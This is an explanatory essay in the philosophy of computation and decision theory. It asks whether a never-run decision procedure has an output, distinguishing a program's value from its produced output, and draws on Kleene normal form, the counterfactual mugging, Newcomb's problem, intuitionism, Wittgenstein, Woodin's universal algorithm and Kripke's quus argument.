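# Whether a program that is never run has an output, and how its counterfactual outputs should be defined

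## The question and the terms it needs

A decision procedure is a program that takes an observation and returns an action. Decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, often uses thought experiments in which another party predicts what a decision procedure returns and pays out money based on the prediction. Usually the agent goes on to face the situation in question, so the procedure runs and everyone can see its output. In a few of these thought experiments, though, the prediction concerns an observation that the agent never makes. The payout then depends on what the procedure would return on an input it never receives, which raises the question of whether such an output exists. Mathematics, statistics and the theory of causation each contain a definition that might supply one, but the definitions do not always agree.

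In a 2014 exchange on LessWrong, a forum where decision theory is often discussed, Benja Fallenstein and Scott Garrabrant considered programs that are never run. Fallenstein had posted about "l-zombies", programs that would compute a person's thoughts if anyone ran them but that nobody ever runs. Garrabrant argued in the comments that a decision procedure has an output even if nobody runs it, just as pi has a googolth digit (the one in position 10^100) even if nobody calculates it. The only problem, Garrabrant wrote, is that nobody knows what the output is.

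Another commenter said flatly that an unrun procedure has no output. "There is something that would be the output if you ran it", but that is a different matter. The same commenter rejected the comparison with pi, because pi's digits stay the same whether or not anyone works them out, whereas some facts about a program, such as whether it has ever printed a given sentence, change when somebody runs it. A third participant did not see why the question was contentious. What would happen if X were done is a potential outcome, one of the most common things statisticians estimate. An agronomist, for example, may ask how a plot of land would have done with a different fertiliser.

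Other comments in the thread suggest that much of the disagreement was about the word "output". Garrabrant explained that the claim was about "the computation as an abstract function", and accepted that a program has to run to do anything in the world. One opponent then thought that they probably agreed, but added that the claim, read this way, was too weak to prove what Garrabrant had wanted to prove with it. Another commenter proposed finding a second word, arguing that Garrabrant's sense of "output" was much more useful for analysing decision procedures.

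### Value and produced output

A second word does help. It needs a few others around it.

A program is a finite list of exact instructions. An input is whatever the program starts from, such as a number, a line of text, or a report that a coin has landed tails. A run is a physical process that carries out the program's instructions on a particular input. A laptop can carry out a run, and so can a person with a pencil. A program halts on an input if its instructions lead to a final step after finitely many steps. Some programs never halt, such as one that starts at zero and keeps adding one until the total is negative.

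The value of a program on an input is what the program's rules mathematically assign to that input, whether or not anyone runs the program. It is usually written in function notation, so if P is a program that adds a number to itself, then P(7) = 14, even if no computers exist. A program that would never halt on an input has no value for that input.

A produced output is the event of a machine delivering a result at the end of a run. It happens at a particular time and place, uses electricity, and can be wrong. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a useful example, though for a different purpose, in which two calculators on different sides of the world are both adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees one of them show 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too, but not certain, because a cosmic ray might have struck the circuitry. The example has one value, the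 sum, and two produced outputs. A cosmic ray could make a produced output wrong, but it couldn't change the sum. Yudkowsky and Soares use "output" for both the value and the produced outputs, as most people do. The context makes the meaning clear enough in their example, but it doesn't when a program is never run.

The possible combinations are few enough to list.

| Situation | Value | Produced output |
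|---|---|---|
| The program halts on the input and a sound machine runs it | Yes | Yes, and it matches the value |
| The program halts on the input and a faulty machine runs it | Yes | Perhaps, and it may not match |
| The program halts on the input and nobody runs it | Yes | No |
| The program never halts on the input and a sound machine runs it | No | No |
| The program never halts on the input and nobody runs it | No | No |

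Garrabrant and the commenter who contradicted him were arguing about a program that would halt but that nobody runs. If "output" means the value, Garrabrant is right, because the program's rules assign a value to the input whether or not anyone runs it. If it means the produced output, the critic is right, because no machine has produced anything. These claims are compatible, and the critic's point about changing properties is consistent with both. Running a program can change whether it has ever printed "pay", which is a fact about its history, but not whether its rules assign "pay" to a certain input, which, like its length, is a fact about its instructions.

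Both of them overlooked that a program may never halt on some inputs. This is easy to miss in the comparison with pi, because the known methods for finding a digit of pi always halt. When a program does not halt, there is no value for Garrabrant to point to, and nothing that "would be the output" if somebody ran it. So the claim that a decision procedure has an output even when nobody runs it holds only for inputs on which the procedure halts. A smaller proviso is that if the instructions call for random numbers, the rules and the input do not fix a value by themselves, so the stored random numbers (the seed) must count as part of what the program starts from.

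Anyone can use the word "value" in this way without saying what sort of thing a value is. Yudkowsky and Soares show the same restraint when they speak of a mathematical function that a decision-maker carries out. They say in a footnote that they do so to simplify the exposition, and that they are agnostic about the metaphysical status of computations.

### What the distinction leaves open

Separating the two senses settles the verbal part of the dispute but leaves harder questions, including what fixes the value. The rules by which a program "assigns" the output 14 to the input 7 are a finite text, and for most inputs nobody has ever followed them to the end. Someone might accept that the text determines each step and still doubt that it has already determined the result of a billion steps that nobody has taken. Garrabrant's example assumes that the googolth digit of pi already has a value.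 Most mathematicians would assume this too, but the assumption needs a defence.

The word "would" in "what the program would return if you ran it" refers to an imagined physical event, so the answer may depend on which machine one imagines and what state it is in. The answer agrees with the value if the machine works correctly, but it may not if the machine is faulty, and then the critic's phrase and Garrabrant's refer to different things even though neither involves an actual run. The appeal to potential outcomes introduces a third reading. Statisticians devised that notion for things like plots of land, where no list of instructions determines how much wheat will grow, and we should check whether it carries over to programs without loss.

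In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output of that function would lead to the best result. They contrast this with causal decision theory by distinguishing a type, or general pattern, from a token, or particular instance of it. A causal reasoner imagines changing one token, this action here and now, while a functional reasoner imagines changing the type. That comes close to the difference between changing a produced output and changing a value. But a value holds, in their words, "of logical necessity". If a decision function assigns "cooperate" to some input, there is no possible world in which it assigns "defect" to the same input, just as there is none in which 6288 and 1048 add up to something other than 7336. An agent who wonders what would follow if its own procedure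 returned something else may therefore be supposing something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions the main drawback of their theory relative to causal decision theory.

### Program D and the counterfactual mugging

Let D be a decision procedure that takes the report of a coin toss, "heads" or "tails", and returns either "pay" or "refuse". Suppose D("tails") = "pay". D could consist of a single line or ten million lines that weigh costs against benefits, as long as it halts on both reports. Its values on "heads" and "tails" together form a policy, which assigns an action to every possible observation, including observations that never occur.

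*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a bargain that depends on what such a program would return. Omega, a predictor known to be honest, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega asks for nothing and gives the agent $10,000, provided that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. If D is the agent, it must return "pay" on "tails" to qualify for the $10,000. The table compares D with a program that differs only in returning "refuse" on "tails".

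| Value on "tails" | The coin lands heads | The coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| "pay" | Agent gains $10,000 | Agent loses $100 |
| "refuse" | No money changes hands | No money changes hands |

Suppose the coin lands heads. Nobody asks for $100, and no machine ever runs D on "tails", so there is no produced output for that input. Yet the agent receives $10,000, and an agent whose program had the value "refuse" for that input would have received nothing. The payment therefore cannot depend on a produced output. It depends directly on the predictor's forecast, but the forecast is correct only if it matches D("tails"), so with a predictor who makes no mistakes, the payment depends on the value.

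The predictor might make its forecast by running D on "tails", which would produce an output inside the predictor's machine. Nesov does not rule this out, because he writes only that Omega "can compute the counterfactual truth", without saying how. Program D's case requires a stronger stipulation, that D is never run on "tails" and the predictor makes its forecast some other way, perhaps by proving something about D's instructions. A predictor may not always be able to do this, but that does not affect the description of the case.

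Nesov tells the story from the opposite side, after the coin has landed tails. The agent has $100 and hears about the $10,000 prize that heads would have brought. Here the decision procedure does run on "tails" and produces an output, but the prize is never awarded. The bargain therefore always involves something that doesn't happen, either the prize or, when the coin lands heads, the run on "tails".

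*Embedded Agency* (2019), which credits the problem to Nesov, uses the term "observation counterfactual" for a supposition about what the world would be like if the agent had observed different facts. When the coin lands heads, D("tails") is the output under such a supposition.

Nesov also ruled out some simple reasons to pay. The agent learns of the game only after the toss, so it cannot commit itself beforehand by signing a contract that would cost it $1,000 if it refused. The offer comes once and the agent never meets Omega again, so it cannot pay now in the hope of winning a later toss. Nesov also asks the reader to assume a deterministic coin that lands the same way in nearly all branches of a quantum universe, so the agent cannot justify paying by supposing that a copy in another branch is collecting the prize. Before the toss, being disposed to pay is worth $4,950 on average, compared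 with nothing for being disposed to refuse. Decision theories disagree about whether that average should still persuade an agent who has seen tails to pay.

### Newcomb's problem

The counterfactual mugging belongs to a family of puzzles that began with Robert Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). Nozick named the problem after William Newcomb, the physicist who first formulated it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. In the problem, an agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and has put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

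| | Forecast: opaque box only | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. Philosophers say that two-boxing dominates, meaning that it does better whatever the predictor has forecast. But the odds favour taking only the opaque box. Yudkowsky and Soares assume the predictor is right 99% of the time. If that rate holds for both choices, people who take only the opaque box average $990,000, while people who take both average $11,000. Nozick's title refers to the two principles that conflict here, dominance and the maximisation of expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average worth of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

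Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal consequences, while under evidential decision theory it chooses the act that would be the best news to learn it had chosen. In Newcomb's problem, the standard causal view favours taking both boxes, since nothing the agent does now can change what is in them. The standard evidential view favours taking one, since having taken one is strong evidence of a million dollars. Allan Gibbard and William Harper described the contrast in 1978 as one between an act's efficacy and its value as news, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows them in distinguishing acts that bring about a good outcome from acts that are merely signs of one.

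Newcomb's problem is an easier case than the counterfactual mugging because the agent's decision procedure eventually runs on the input the predictor considered. The predictor acts first, but the agent later stands in front of the boxes, the procedure receives that observation as its input, and the resulting action can be compared with the forecast. In the counterfactual mugging, when the coin has landed heads, the decision procedure D is never run on "tails". If the predictor had misjudged D("tails") and kept the $10,000, nothing that happened afterwards would reveal the mistake.

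## Whether an uncomputed value is already settled

Garrabrant's comparison with the googolth digit of pi works only if that digit is settled before anyone calculates it, and only if an unrun program resembles pi in the relevant way. Both conditions are easier to judge once it is clear what "program e returns y on input x" amounts to when nobody has run e. The standard analysis is that of the logician Stephen Kleene, in *Recursive Predicates and Quantifiers* (1943). Logicians call it Kleene's normal form, and in modern notation it reads:

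> Program e returns y on input x exactly when there is a number s such that T(e, x, s) holds and U(s) = y.

The number e codes the program's text, and the input, x, is also a number. The test T(e, x, s) holds when the number s codes a complete record of program e working on x, from its first step to its last. The function U reads the result from the end of that record.

Both T and U are "primitive recursive", which means they can be computed using only loops whose length is known before they begin, so neither computation can run forever. Open Logic Project's *The Normal Form Theorem* gives the full formula as f(x) ≃ U(μs T(e, x, s)), where μs means "the least s such that" and ≃ means that both sides have the same value or neither has one. A computer could follow the formula by testing s = 0, then s = 1, and so on until T holds. This search is the only part that might not finish, and it runs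 forever if the program never halts on x, because then no number passes the test.

### The record of a three-step program

A program adds one to its input, doubles the result and then subtracts one. On the input 1, it goes through the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3.

| Step | Instruction | Number in hand afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (none) | 1 |
| 1 | Add one | 2 |
| 2 | Double | 4 |
| 3 | Subtract one, then stop | 3 |

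The record is the list 1, 2, 4, 3. To turn the list into a single number, we can use the prime-power coding in York University's *Kleene Normal Form*, a set of lecture notes. Each entry in the list becomes the exponent of a prime, with one added so that an entry of zero still leaves a trace. The record becomes

s = 2² × 3³ × 5⁵ × 7⁴ = 810,337,500.

Anyone can recover the list by factoring s and subtracting one from each exponent. T then checks that the first entry is the input, that each later entry follows from the one before by the right instruction, and that the list stops where the program stops. U takes the last entry, 3. (A program that jumps about among its instructions would need a line number in each entry too.)

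This toy program can serve as a version of D, the decision procedure from the counterfactual mugging, if the inputs 0 and 1 stand for "heads" and "tails" and the outputs 1 and 3 stand for "refuse" and "pay". The program returns 1 on input 0 and 3 on input 1, so it refuses on heads and pays on tails. D("tails") = "pay" is then a fact about the prime factors of 810,337,500.

### What "there is" claims

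Here, "there is a number s" is the same sort of claim as "there is a prime number between 20 and 30". It contains no reference to a machine, date or place, and it can be true even if nobody has written s down. So the normal form gives an exact condition for a program to have a value, and that condition doesn't require the program to have produced an output.

A physical run is related to s more loosely. If a sound machine ran the three-step program on 1, someone could copy down its memory after each step and calculate 810,337,500 from the copies. If a fault turned the last 3 into a 4, the same procedure would give 5,672,362,500, which fails the test T. The faulty machine would have produced an output, but the number coding its history would not be a record of the program.

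The normal form also applies to the digits of pi. Let p be the code of a program that takes a number n and returns the nth decimal digit of pi. Then "the googolth digit of pi is 3" means that some number s satisfies T(p, 10^100, s) and U(s) = 3. The claim that D returns "pay" on "tails" has the same form, so Garrabrant's comparison is sound in that respect. We should be ready to give the same answer about the digit and about the output of an unrun program that is certain to halt.

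### Why a weak theory proves every result that a program reaches

If a program halts, the axioms of arithmetic settle its output. Suppose that e returns y on x. Then some number s is a record of the computation, and a proof can write s out in full and check T(e, x, s). The check takes a finite number of additions, multiplications and comparisons between particular numbers. Even a theory too weak to prove that a + b = b + a for all numbers is enough to prove the results of these calculations. Since s is a record, the proof can then conclude that a record exists.

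So the computation itself provides the material for the proof, as Hamkins (2018) remarks in *The modal logic of arithmetic potentialism and the universal algorithm*. Kleene had made a more general point about conditions of the form "there is a number x that stands in relation R to a". If a mechanical check can decide whether R holds, there is a formal system that proves every true instance of the condition and no false ones.

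A program that runs forever, by contrast, has no final record to copy into a proof. Kleene showed that no formal system proves every true statement that a program never halts without also proving some false ones.

This is reassuring about the axioms, but it shouldn't persuade anyone who doubts that uncomputed values exist. A proof built this way is at least as long as the record it copies. No one could write out either for the googolth digit of pi, and a person who doubts that the record exists has the same reason to doubt that the proof does.

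### How far away the googolth digit is

In December 2025 the technology publication StorageReview announced that it had calculated pi to 314 trillion digits, according to ScienceAlert. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (June 2026) lists this as the record, ahead of an earlier calculation of 300 trillion. The computation took nearly 110 days on a single server, averaging about 33 million digits a second. At that pace a googol digits would take roughly 10^85 years, compared with the universe's age of a little over 10^10 years.

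Memory is an even harder obstacle to overcome. Lipton (2009), in *Cook's Class Contains Pi*, explains that the fast methods for calculating every digit of pi up to a given point need storage proportional to the number of digits. A googol (10^100) digits would not fit in the observable universe, which by the usual estimate contains about 10^80 atoms.

A different kind of algorithm avoids the storage problem. In 1995 David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe found a way to calculate a binary digit of pi without first calculating the digits before it. Lipton explains the method with a simpler number, the natural logarithm of 2, which equals the sum of 1/(k × 2^k) over all positive integers k. Multiplying the sum by 2^n moves the binary point n places to the right. The whole-number part then holds only the earlier digits and can be discarded. The next digit is 0 if the remaining fraction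 is below one half and 1 if it is above.

The method saves work by discarding the whole-number part of each term. In each of the first n terms, 2^(n−k)/k, only the remainder of 2^(n−k) on division by k matters, and repeated squaring finds that remainder quickly, just as it computes 3^17 in five multiplications. The terms after the nth shrink so fast that only a few are needed. Bailey, Borwein and Plouffe found a series of the same type for pi, in powers of 16.

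The method needs very little memory, but it must still add up about n terms. A computer that added a billion billion terms a second would need around 3 × 10^74 years to reach position 10^100. The result would be a binary digit, and Garrabrant presumably meant a decimal one. A commenter on Lipton's post describes PiHex, a project that ran the method on several hundred computers for two years and finished in 2000 with the quadrillionth binary digit of pi, a 0. The googolth position is 10^85 times further out.

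### Realism

A realist about mathematics holds that the googolth digit is already a particular digit, whether or not anyone can find out which. The simplest argument for this is that the starting state is fixed and the instructions allow exactly one next state after each step, so it is hard to see how the result could be open.

The realist can draw a second argument from PiHex. When it reported a 0 in the quadrillionth binary place, nobody knew most of the earlier digits. No calculation of all the digits in order got that far for another quarter of a century, since 300 trillion decimal digits correspond to slightly under a quadrillion binary ones and 314 trillion to slightly over. Unless somebody had made a mistake, the longer calculation had to give a 0 in that place too, even though it used a different method and started from the first digit. The realist can easily explain this by saying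 that the digit was 0 all along.

Kleene seems to have thought about arithmetic in roughly this way. He wrote that propositions about the natural numbers "have meaning, independently of or prior to the consideration of formal postulates". Critics usually complain that realism leaves too much unexplained. Rodych (2000), in *Wittgenstein's Anti-Modal Finitism*, describes realism as a default position that philosophers adopt because we seem to discover mathematical truths but don't observe them. He objects that realists say nothing significant about how, or whether, non-physical facts have causal contact with human beings.

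### Intuitionism

The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer founded intuitionism, which treats mathematics as a mental construction. Intuitionists accept a proof that a number with some property exists only if the proof gives such a number or a method for constructing one. They therefore do not automatically accept the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false. To assert "A or not A", they need a way to establish one of the two.

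In classical logic, it is trivial that every program, when given its own code number as input, either halts or never halts. Kleene proposed that a constructive proof of this claim would have to come with a computable function that determines, for each program, which alternative holds. He also proved that no such function exists, so on his proposal nobody can prove the claim constructively.

An intuitionist can, however, assert that the googolth digit is 3 or is not 3 without knowing which, because there is a method for calculating it that is certain to finish and must give one of ten digits. The philosopher Michael Dummett later gave intuitionism a basis in the theory of meaning. He argued that understanding a mathematical statement means being able to recognise a proof of it, so it makes no sense to call a statement true if nothing could ever show that it was. A statement about the googolth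 digit meets this condition, because a completed calculation would show whether it was true.

A lot depends here on the method being certain to finish, and Lipton found that this had not been proved for the digit-extraction algorithm. If the fraction comes out extremely close to one half, as it would at the start of a long run of 1s, limited precision cannot distinguish 0.0111… from 0.1000…. The usual precision is enough in practice, but Bailey, Borwein and Plouffe did not prove how much would always be enough, and Lipton concluded that their procedure was not really an algorithm. He also suggested a repair that uses proven limits on how closely fractions can approximate pi, since a long run of identical digits would amount to a very good approximation. A commenter worked out that such a limit restricts any run starting at position n to a length proportional to n, which gives the intuitionist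 a guarantee that the method finishes.

### Strict finitism

A strict finitist, or ultrafinitist, objects that the intuitionist accepts calculations nobody could carry out. Calculating the googolth digit would take longer than the stars will last, and the notes would not fit in the universe. If a method counts only when someone can carry it out, there is no method for this digit, and the strict finitist has no reason to agree that it is 3 or not 3. An intuitionist who replies that the calculation is possible "in principle" is ignoring the limits of time and memory, as the realist does to a greater extent.

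Hamkins notes that it can be difficult to say what strict finitists are committed to. They accept small numbers and grow more hesitant as numbers get larger, but many don't want to name a largest number. He suggests thinking of a "realm of feasibility" that grows with time, which numbers need not enter in order of size. A very large number with a short description, such as 2^(2^100), might enter before smaller numbers that nobody could describe briefly. In the case of pi, a strict finitist could admit a googol, which has a short name. But the record s for the googolth digit is a number with more than a googol digits, at least with the methods described above, and it has no evident short description apart from "the record of that calculation".

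Dummett thought strict finitism incoherent. One can reach zero by counting, and if one can reach a number, it seems that one can also reach the next. By induction, one can reach every number, including those the strict finitist wanted to exclude. A strict finitist can reject the second premise but will struggle to say where it fails. I think this shows that "feasible" has no sharp boundary, which is less damaging than Dummett supposed, because the googolth digit is not a borderline case.

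### Wittgenstein on steps nobody has taken

In the writings of his middle period, from about 1929 to 1933, Ludwig Wittgenstein held that an irrational number is a law for producing digits, not a finished string of them. On this view pi "endlessly yields" decimal places, as Rodych quotes him, but there is no completed expansion that already contains the googolth place. Rodych takes the underlying principle to be that possibility is not actuality, so the fact that we can continue a series does not mean that the continuation already exists.

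Wittgenstein went further than Brouwer. For Brouwer, someone who finds a 7 in pi (the first is at the thirteenth decimal place) has proved that there is a 7 in pi. According to Rodych, Wittgenstein thought that this person had answered only the question about that place. He regarded any expression that ranges over infinitely many numbers as senseless, even after someone has found an example. Kleene's "there is a number s" is such an expression, so Wittgenstein could accept that 810,337,500 passes the test T for the three-step program, but he would have to reject the more general statement that a record exists.

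He also denied that mathematicians discover connections that were there already. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein's Philosophy of Mathematics* sums up his view of proof by saying that no path from axioms to theorem exists before somebody constructs it. If a calculation is a kind of proof, the same applies to the path from the rule for pi to its googolth digit. In the *Philosophical Investigations* he imagined a pupil who has learned to add two, and who continues after 1000 with 1004 and 1008, convinced that this is going on in the same way. The teacher's examples and explanations are finite, and the pupil can read all of them so that they fit. This puts pressure on the realist's claim that the instructions allow only one next state, because the pupil also thinks that they allow only one. (Saul Kripke later extended the worry to machines.)

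The realist can answer that the doubt, if sound, applies everywhere. If a cosmic ray makes a calculator show 7335 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, we say the calculator has made an error, which seems to require that there was already a right answer. Wittgenstein could reply that we call the display wrong only after doing the sum ourselves, and that doing the sum gives us the standard. This reply fits what happens when people check calculations, but it also implies that a display nobody checks is neither right nor wrong, which is harder to accept.

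### Programs unlike pi

The comparison with pi can fail in more than one way for programs that may never halt. A realist says that whether such a program halts is also settled, because either some number encodes a record of a halting run or none does. An intuitionist doesn't accept that the question is settled without a proof that the program halts or a proof that it never does.

Sometimes the usual axioms provide no such proof. Let F be a program that takes a program's code number and searches the proofs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the natural numbers, for one showing that the given program never halts on its own code number. F halts if it finds one. Now give F its own code number. If Peano arithmetic proved that F never halts on this input, F would find the proof and halt, so Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. Assuming that Peano arithmetic proves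 only truths, no such proof exists, so F runs forever and the axioms can't prove that it does. They can't prove that F halts either, since that is false. Kleene's version of the argument applies to any formal system whose proofs a program can check, so if we add "F never halts" as an axiom, the same argument gives another program that runs forever without the new system being able to prove it.

F never halts, so it has no output, not even one that the axioms can't prove. If F did halt, the record of its run would supply a proof that it halted, and the question would not be undecided. By the same reasoning, every program whose halting Peano arithmetic leaves undecided runs forever and returns nothing.

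### The universal algorithm

W. Hugh Woodin found a program that shows a much wider gap between axioms and outputs. Explaining it requires models of arithmetic. A model of arithmetic is any collection of objects, with operations of addition and multiplication, that satisfies the axioms. The ordinary natural numbers are the standard model. Nonstandard models also contain extra elements larger than all the ordinary numbers. In a nonstandard model, a program that really runs forever may "halt" after a nonstandard number of steps. The model then contains an element s that passes the test T, but s does not code any list that is finite in the ordinary sense.

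Woodin's program prints a list of numbers. In the simplified version that Hamkins gives, it works in stages. At each stage it looks for a proof that it will not print some particular sequence at that stage and then print nothing more. If it finds one, it prints that very sequence and goes on to the next stage. Each successful stage has to use a smaller portion of the axioms than the stage before, so only finitely many stages can succeed. (The program refers to itself, which a theorem of Kleene's permits.)

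The program prints nothing when run on the ordinary numbers, provided that the axioms are true of them. Suppose it did print something. At its last successful stage, it would have found a proof, from an ordinary finite portion of the axioms, that it would not print this sequence and then stop, even though it did. Peano arithmetic can prove that any such portion of its axioms is consistent with facts of this kind, so no such proof can exist. Successful stages occur only in nonstandard models, where the portion of the axioms can have a nonstandard size.

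The lack of such proofs also makes the program universal. No ordinary proof rules out that the program prints 5, 12, 7 and then stops, so it does exactly that in some model of the axioms. The same is true of every other finite sequence. If the program prints 5, 12, 7 in one model, then for any longer sequence that begins with 5, 12, 7, there is a larger model in which it prints the longer sequence.

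Woodin used the result in a story about prediction and free will. Someone announces that the program will predict your choices. You choose any finite sequence of numbers, and in the right model the program prints your sequence. If you then add more numbers, the program prints the longer sequence in a larger model. But it would not predict your choices as Omega does, because on any computer that works properly it would run without printing anything, whatever you chose.

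Whether the program's output is unsettled depends on whether the standard model has a special status. A realist thinks a program's steps are counted in the ordinary numbers, so the output is empty, and the other models show only how much the axioms leave unproved. Hamkins considers potentialism, the view that the numbers never all exist at once but more can always appear. If they can appear in only one way, he argues, potentialism is close to realism, since everything that will be true is already inevitable. If the numbers can unfold along different branches, it is open whether the next number on the program's list will be even or odd. A serious difficulty for this branching view is that wherever the program prints anything, it does so after more steps than any ordinary number can count, so anyone who is confident about what "finitely many steps" means has a reason to set those models aside.

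### Decision procedures with a time limit

None of these problems affects a decision procedure with a known time limit, meaning a number B that someone can write down such that the procedure always finishes within B steps. We can easily add such a limit to D by including a counter and having D return "refuse" if the counter reaches B before D has produced an answer. The result is a new program, and its output may differ from that of the original, which might have returned "pay" one step later.

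A limit on the number of steps also limits the size of the record. A program can produce only numbers up to a certain size in B steps, so anyone who knows the program, the input and B can calculate a number C larger than any possible record. "There is a number s" then becomes "there is a number s below C", which leaves a finite list of candidates for s.

The procedure must halt, because the counter stops it. The axioms decide its value, because we can prove which candidate passes by checking them one by one. The value is also the same in every model. All models contain the ordinary numbers, with the same sums and products, and as Hamkins notes, extending a model never changes the truth of a statement that only concerns numbers below a given bound. If we put a billion-step counter on Woodin's program, it prints nothing in any model. The output of a program that halts without a known limit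 is equally settled, since the record of its run exists among the ordinary numbers, but with a limit we know this without running the program.

An intuitionist can therefore accept that D("tails") is either "pay" or "refuse", even if D is never run on "tails". For a strict finitist, the answer depends on how large the limit B is. An ordinary laptop can run a billion steps in a few seconds, but a googol steps are as impractical to compute as the googolth digit of pi. Wittgenstein said that he could understand "a proposition with a beginning and an end", and the limit gives the statement about s an end. The limit doesn't solve the problem raised by the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000, because that problem would arise even if the program had only two steps.

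## What a machine that is never switched on would have done

The other reading of "output" in the LessWrong thread was what a machine would do if somebody ran it. One participant gave the example of a pocket calculator that nobody ever switches on. It will never display the sum of 6 and 9, even if we are sure it works. We can still ask what it would have displayed, but the answer depends on its battery and circuits as well as on arithmetic.

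### L-zombies

The thread itself was about Fallenstein's l-zombie, or logical zombie, which isn't conscious because nobody ever runs the program that would compute its thoughts. The name plays on the philosophers' p-zombie, a human body that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experiences. Unlike a p-zombie, an l-zombie exists only as mathematics.

Fallenstein doubted that there are any l-zombies. If space is infinite, as the evidence seems to suggest, every physically possible brain probably exists somewhere. The thought experiment therefore assumes a smaller universe, where most mathematically possible people never exist.

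In such a universe, "I think, therefore I am" is less reassuring, because an l-zombie's program would also produce that sentence, followed by "so I can't be an l-zombie". If the sentence is no evidence of existing, a reasoner can only compare how many programs are run with how many aren't. The unrun programs vastly outnumber the others, so the reasoner should conclude that it is almost certainly an l-zombie. Pointing to the orderly laws of nature doesn't help much, because some unrun programs start with false memories of having observed them.

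Fallenstein refused to accept this conclusion and asked what would happen if everyone trusted the inference. L-zombies would wrongly conclude that they exist, but the conclusion would be correct whenever anyone actually experienced drawing it, which doesn't seem a bad result. Fallenstein endorsed the inference only provisionally, and was still uncomfortable that mathematics could fully explain why a person says "I am conscious" while being conscious required something more. The defence also assumes that an l-zombie's mistakes have no consequences. That assumption is false if a predictor acts on what the l-zombie would say, as in a coin-toss case that Fallenstein goes on to describe.

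### Two suppositions in one claim

The commenter who denied that unrun procedures have outputs also denied that an l-zombie could be wrong about anything. Fallenstein determines what the program says by imagining a world in which somebody runs it, but determines whether it is conscious by considering a world in which nobody does. Neither world contains a program that falsely claims to be conscious, because the program's claim is true in the first and it makes no claim in the second.

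Symbols make this easier to check. For a program M, let R mean that somebody runs M, S that M says "I am conscious", and C that M is conscious. Philosophers write R □→ S for "if R were true, S would be true". If M is an l-zombie, then

> not R, not C, R □→ S, and R □→ C.

A mistaken l-zombie would need S to be true and C to be false in the same world.

| World | R: somebody runs M | S: M says it is conscious | C: M is conscious |
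|---|---|---|---|
| The l-zombie's world | False | False | False |
| The world we imagine | True | True | True |

Neither row has S true and C false, so the critic is right. "R □→ S" and "not C" together do not imply "S and not C".

Garrabrant's reading needs a different formula, M(x) = "I am conscious", where x is the input. This formula is about a value, so it holds in both rows. In the l-zombie's world, both it and "not C" are true, without any mixing. But a value is not an assertion, just as someone who writes "you have now opened this letter" and never posts it has not misled anyone.

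The objection rules out deluded l-zombies, and anyone who is having experiences can conclude that they are not an l-zombie, since l-zombies by definition have none. But part of Fallenstein's worry remains. A person deciding in advance what rule a program should follow cannot make the rule depend on whether the program runs, because R does not appear in M(x) = "I am conscious".

### Plus, quus and the loose wire

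Both sides of that dispute assumed that M, if run, would do what its rules require. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) casts doubt on this kind of assumption. Kripke starts from Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who continues a series in an unexpected way after 1000, and turns the puzzle into one about addition.

Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that the person has always used "plus" for a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

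> x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If the person meant quus, the right answer was 5. Plus and quus agree on all 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, so the person's past answers are no evidence against the sceptic.

A natural reply is that the person was disposed to say 125 before anyone asked. This seems even clearer for a calculator, because its circuits were always going to produce 125. Kripke objects that no real machine has dispositions that match addition. An eight-digit calculator cannot show 60,000,000 + 60,000,000, and nobody can enter a thousand-digit number into it, but addition covers these sums too. What the calculator would do matches addition up to a point, but it matches infinitely many other functions equally well up to the same point.

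Real machines also break. Suppose a loose wire makes a calculator drop every carry. For 68 + 57, it adds 8 and 7, writes 5 and loses the 1. It then adds 6 and 5, writes 1 and loses another 1, so the display shows 15. Even if nobody ever switches this calculator on, it is true that it would have shown 15. But this doesn't tell us whether the machine adds badly or performs carry-free addition perfectly.

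Most people would say that a calculator with a loose wire adds badly, because what counts is how a calculator behaves under normal working conditions. If "normal" means "such that the machine adds correctly", the definition assumes what it was supposed to explain. A better definition, like an engineer's, would list a supply voltage, a temperature range and a wiring diagram, without referring to addition. The loose wire would then count as a fault because it departs from the diagram.

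Kripke answers that the diagram comes from the designer. He argues that a machine's physical properties alone don't determine whether it is malfunctioning, since a designer might have wanted wires to melt or gears to slip. A second designer could have drawn the diagram with the gap in the wire, and the same object would then be working correctly. The sceptic can then ask what made the first designer mean plus and not quus. Specifying normal conditions doesn't settle what a calculator would do with enormous numbers either, because no setting of voltage and temperature gives it unlimited memory. To say what it would do with more memory, we have to imagine someone extending it, and there are many ways to do that.

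D takes only two inputs, so size isn't a problem, but D does raise a small version of the quus problem. If a machine has only ever received "heads", its history fits both a program that would pay on "tails" and one that would refuse. A specification sheet can settle which program the machine would follow. We have the text of D, we can say which voltages stand for which symbols, and we can ask what a machine built to the sheet would return. Accepting the text and the sheet grants more than Kripke's sceptic would allow, but people discussing predictors normally accept both.

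### Whether a rock runs D

A machine's specification sheet links its physical states to symbols. When a commenter asked Fallenstein at what point a program becomes conscious, Fallenstein answered that something in the physical world has to run it. Fallenstein had no rule for deciding whether a given piece of physics runs a given program, and called this a weak point of the view. Another commenter remarked that one can interpret the random motion of molecules in a cup of hot tea as running any program.

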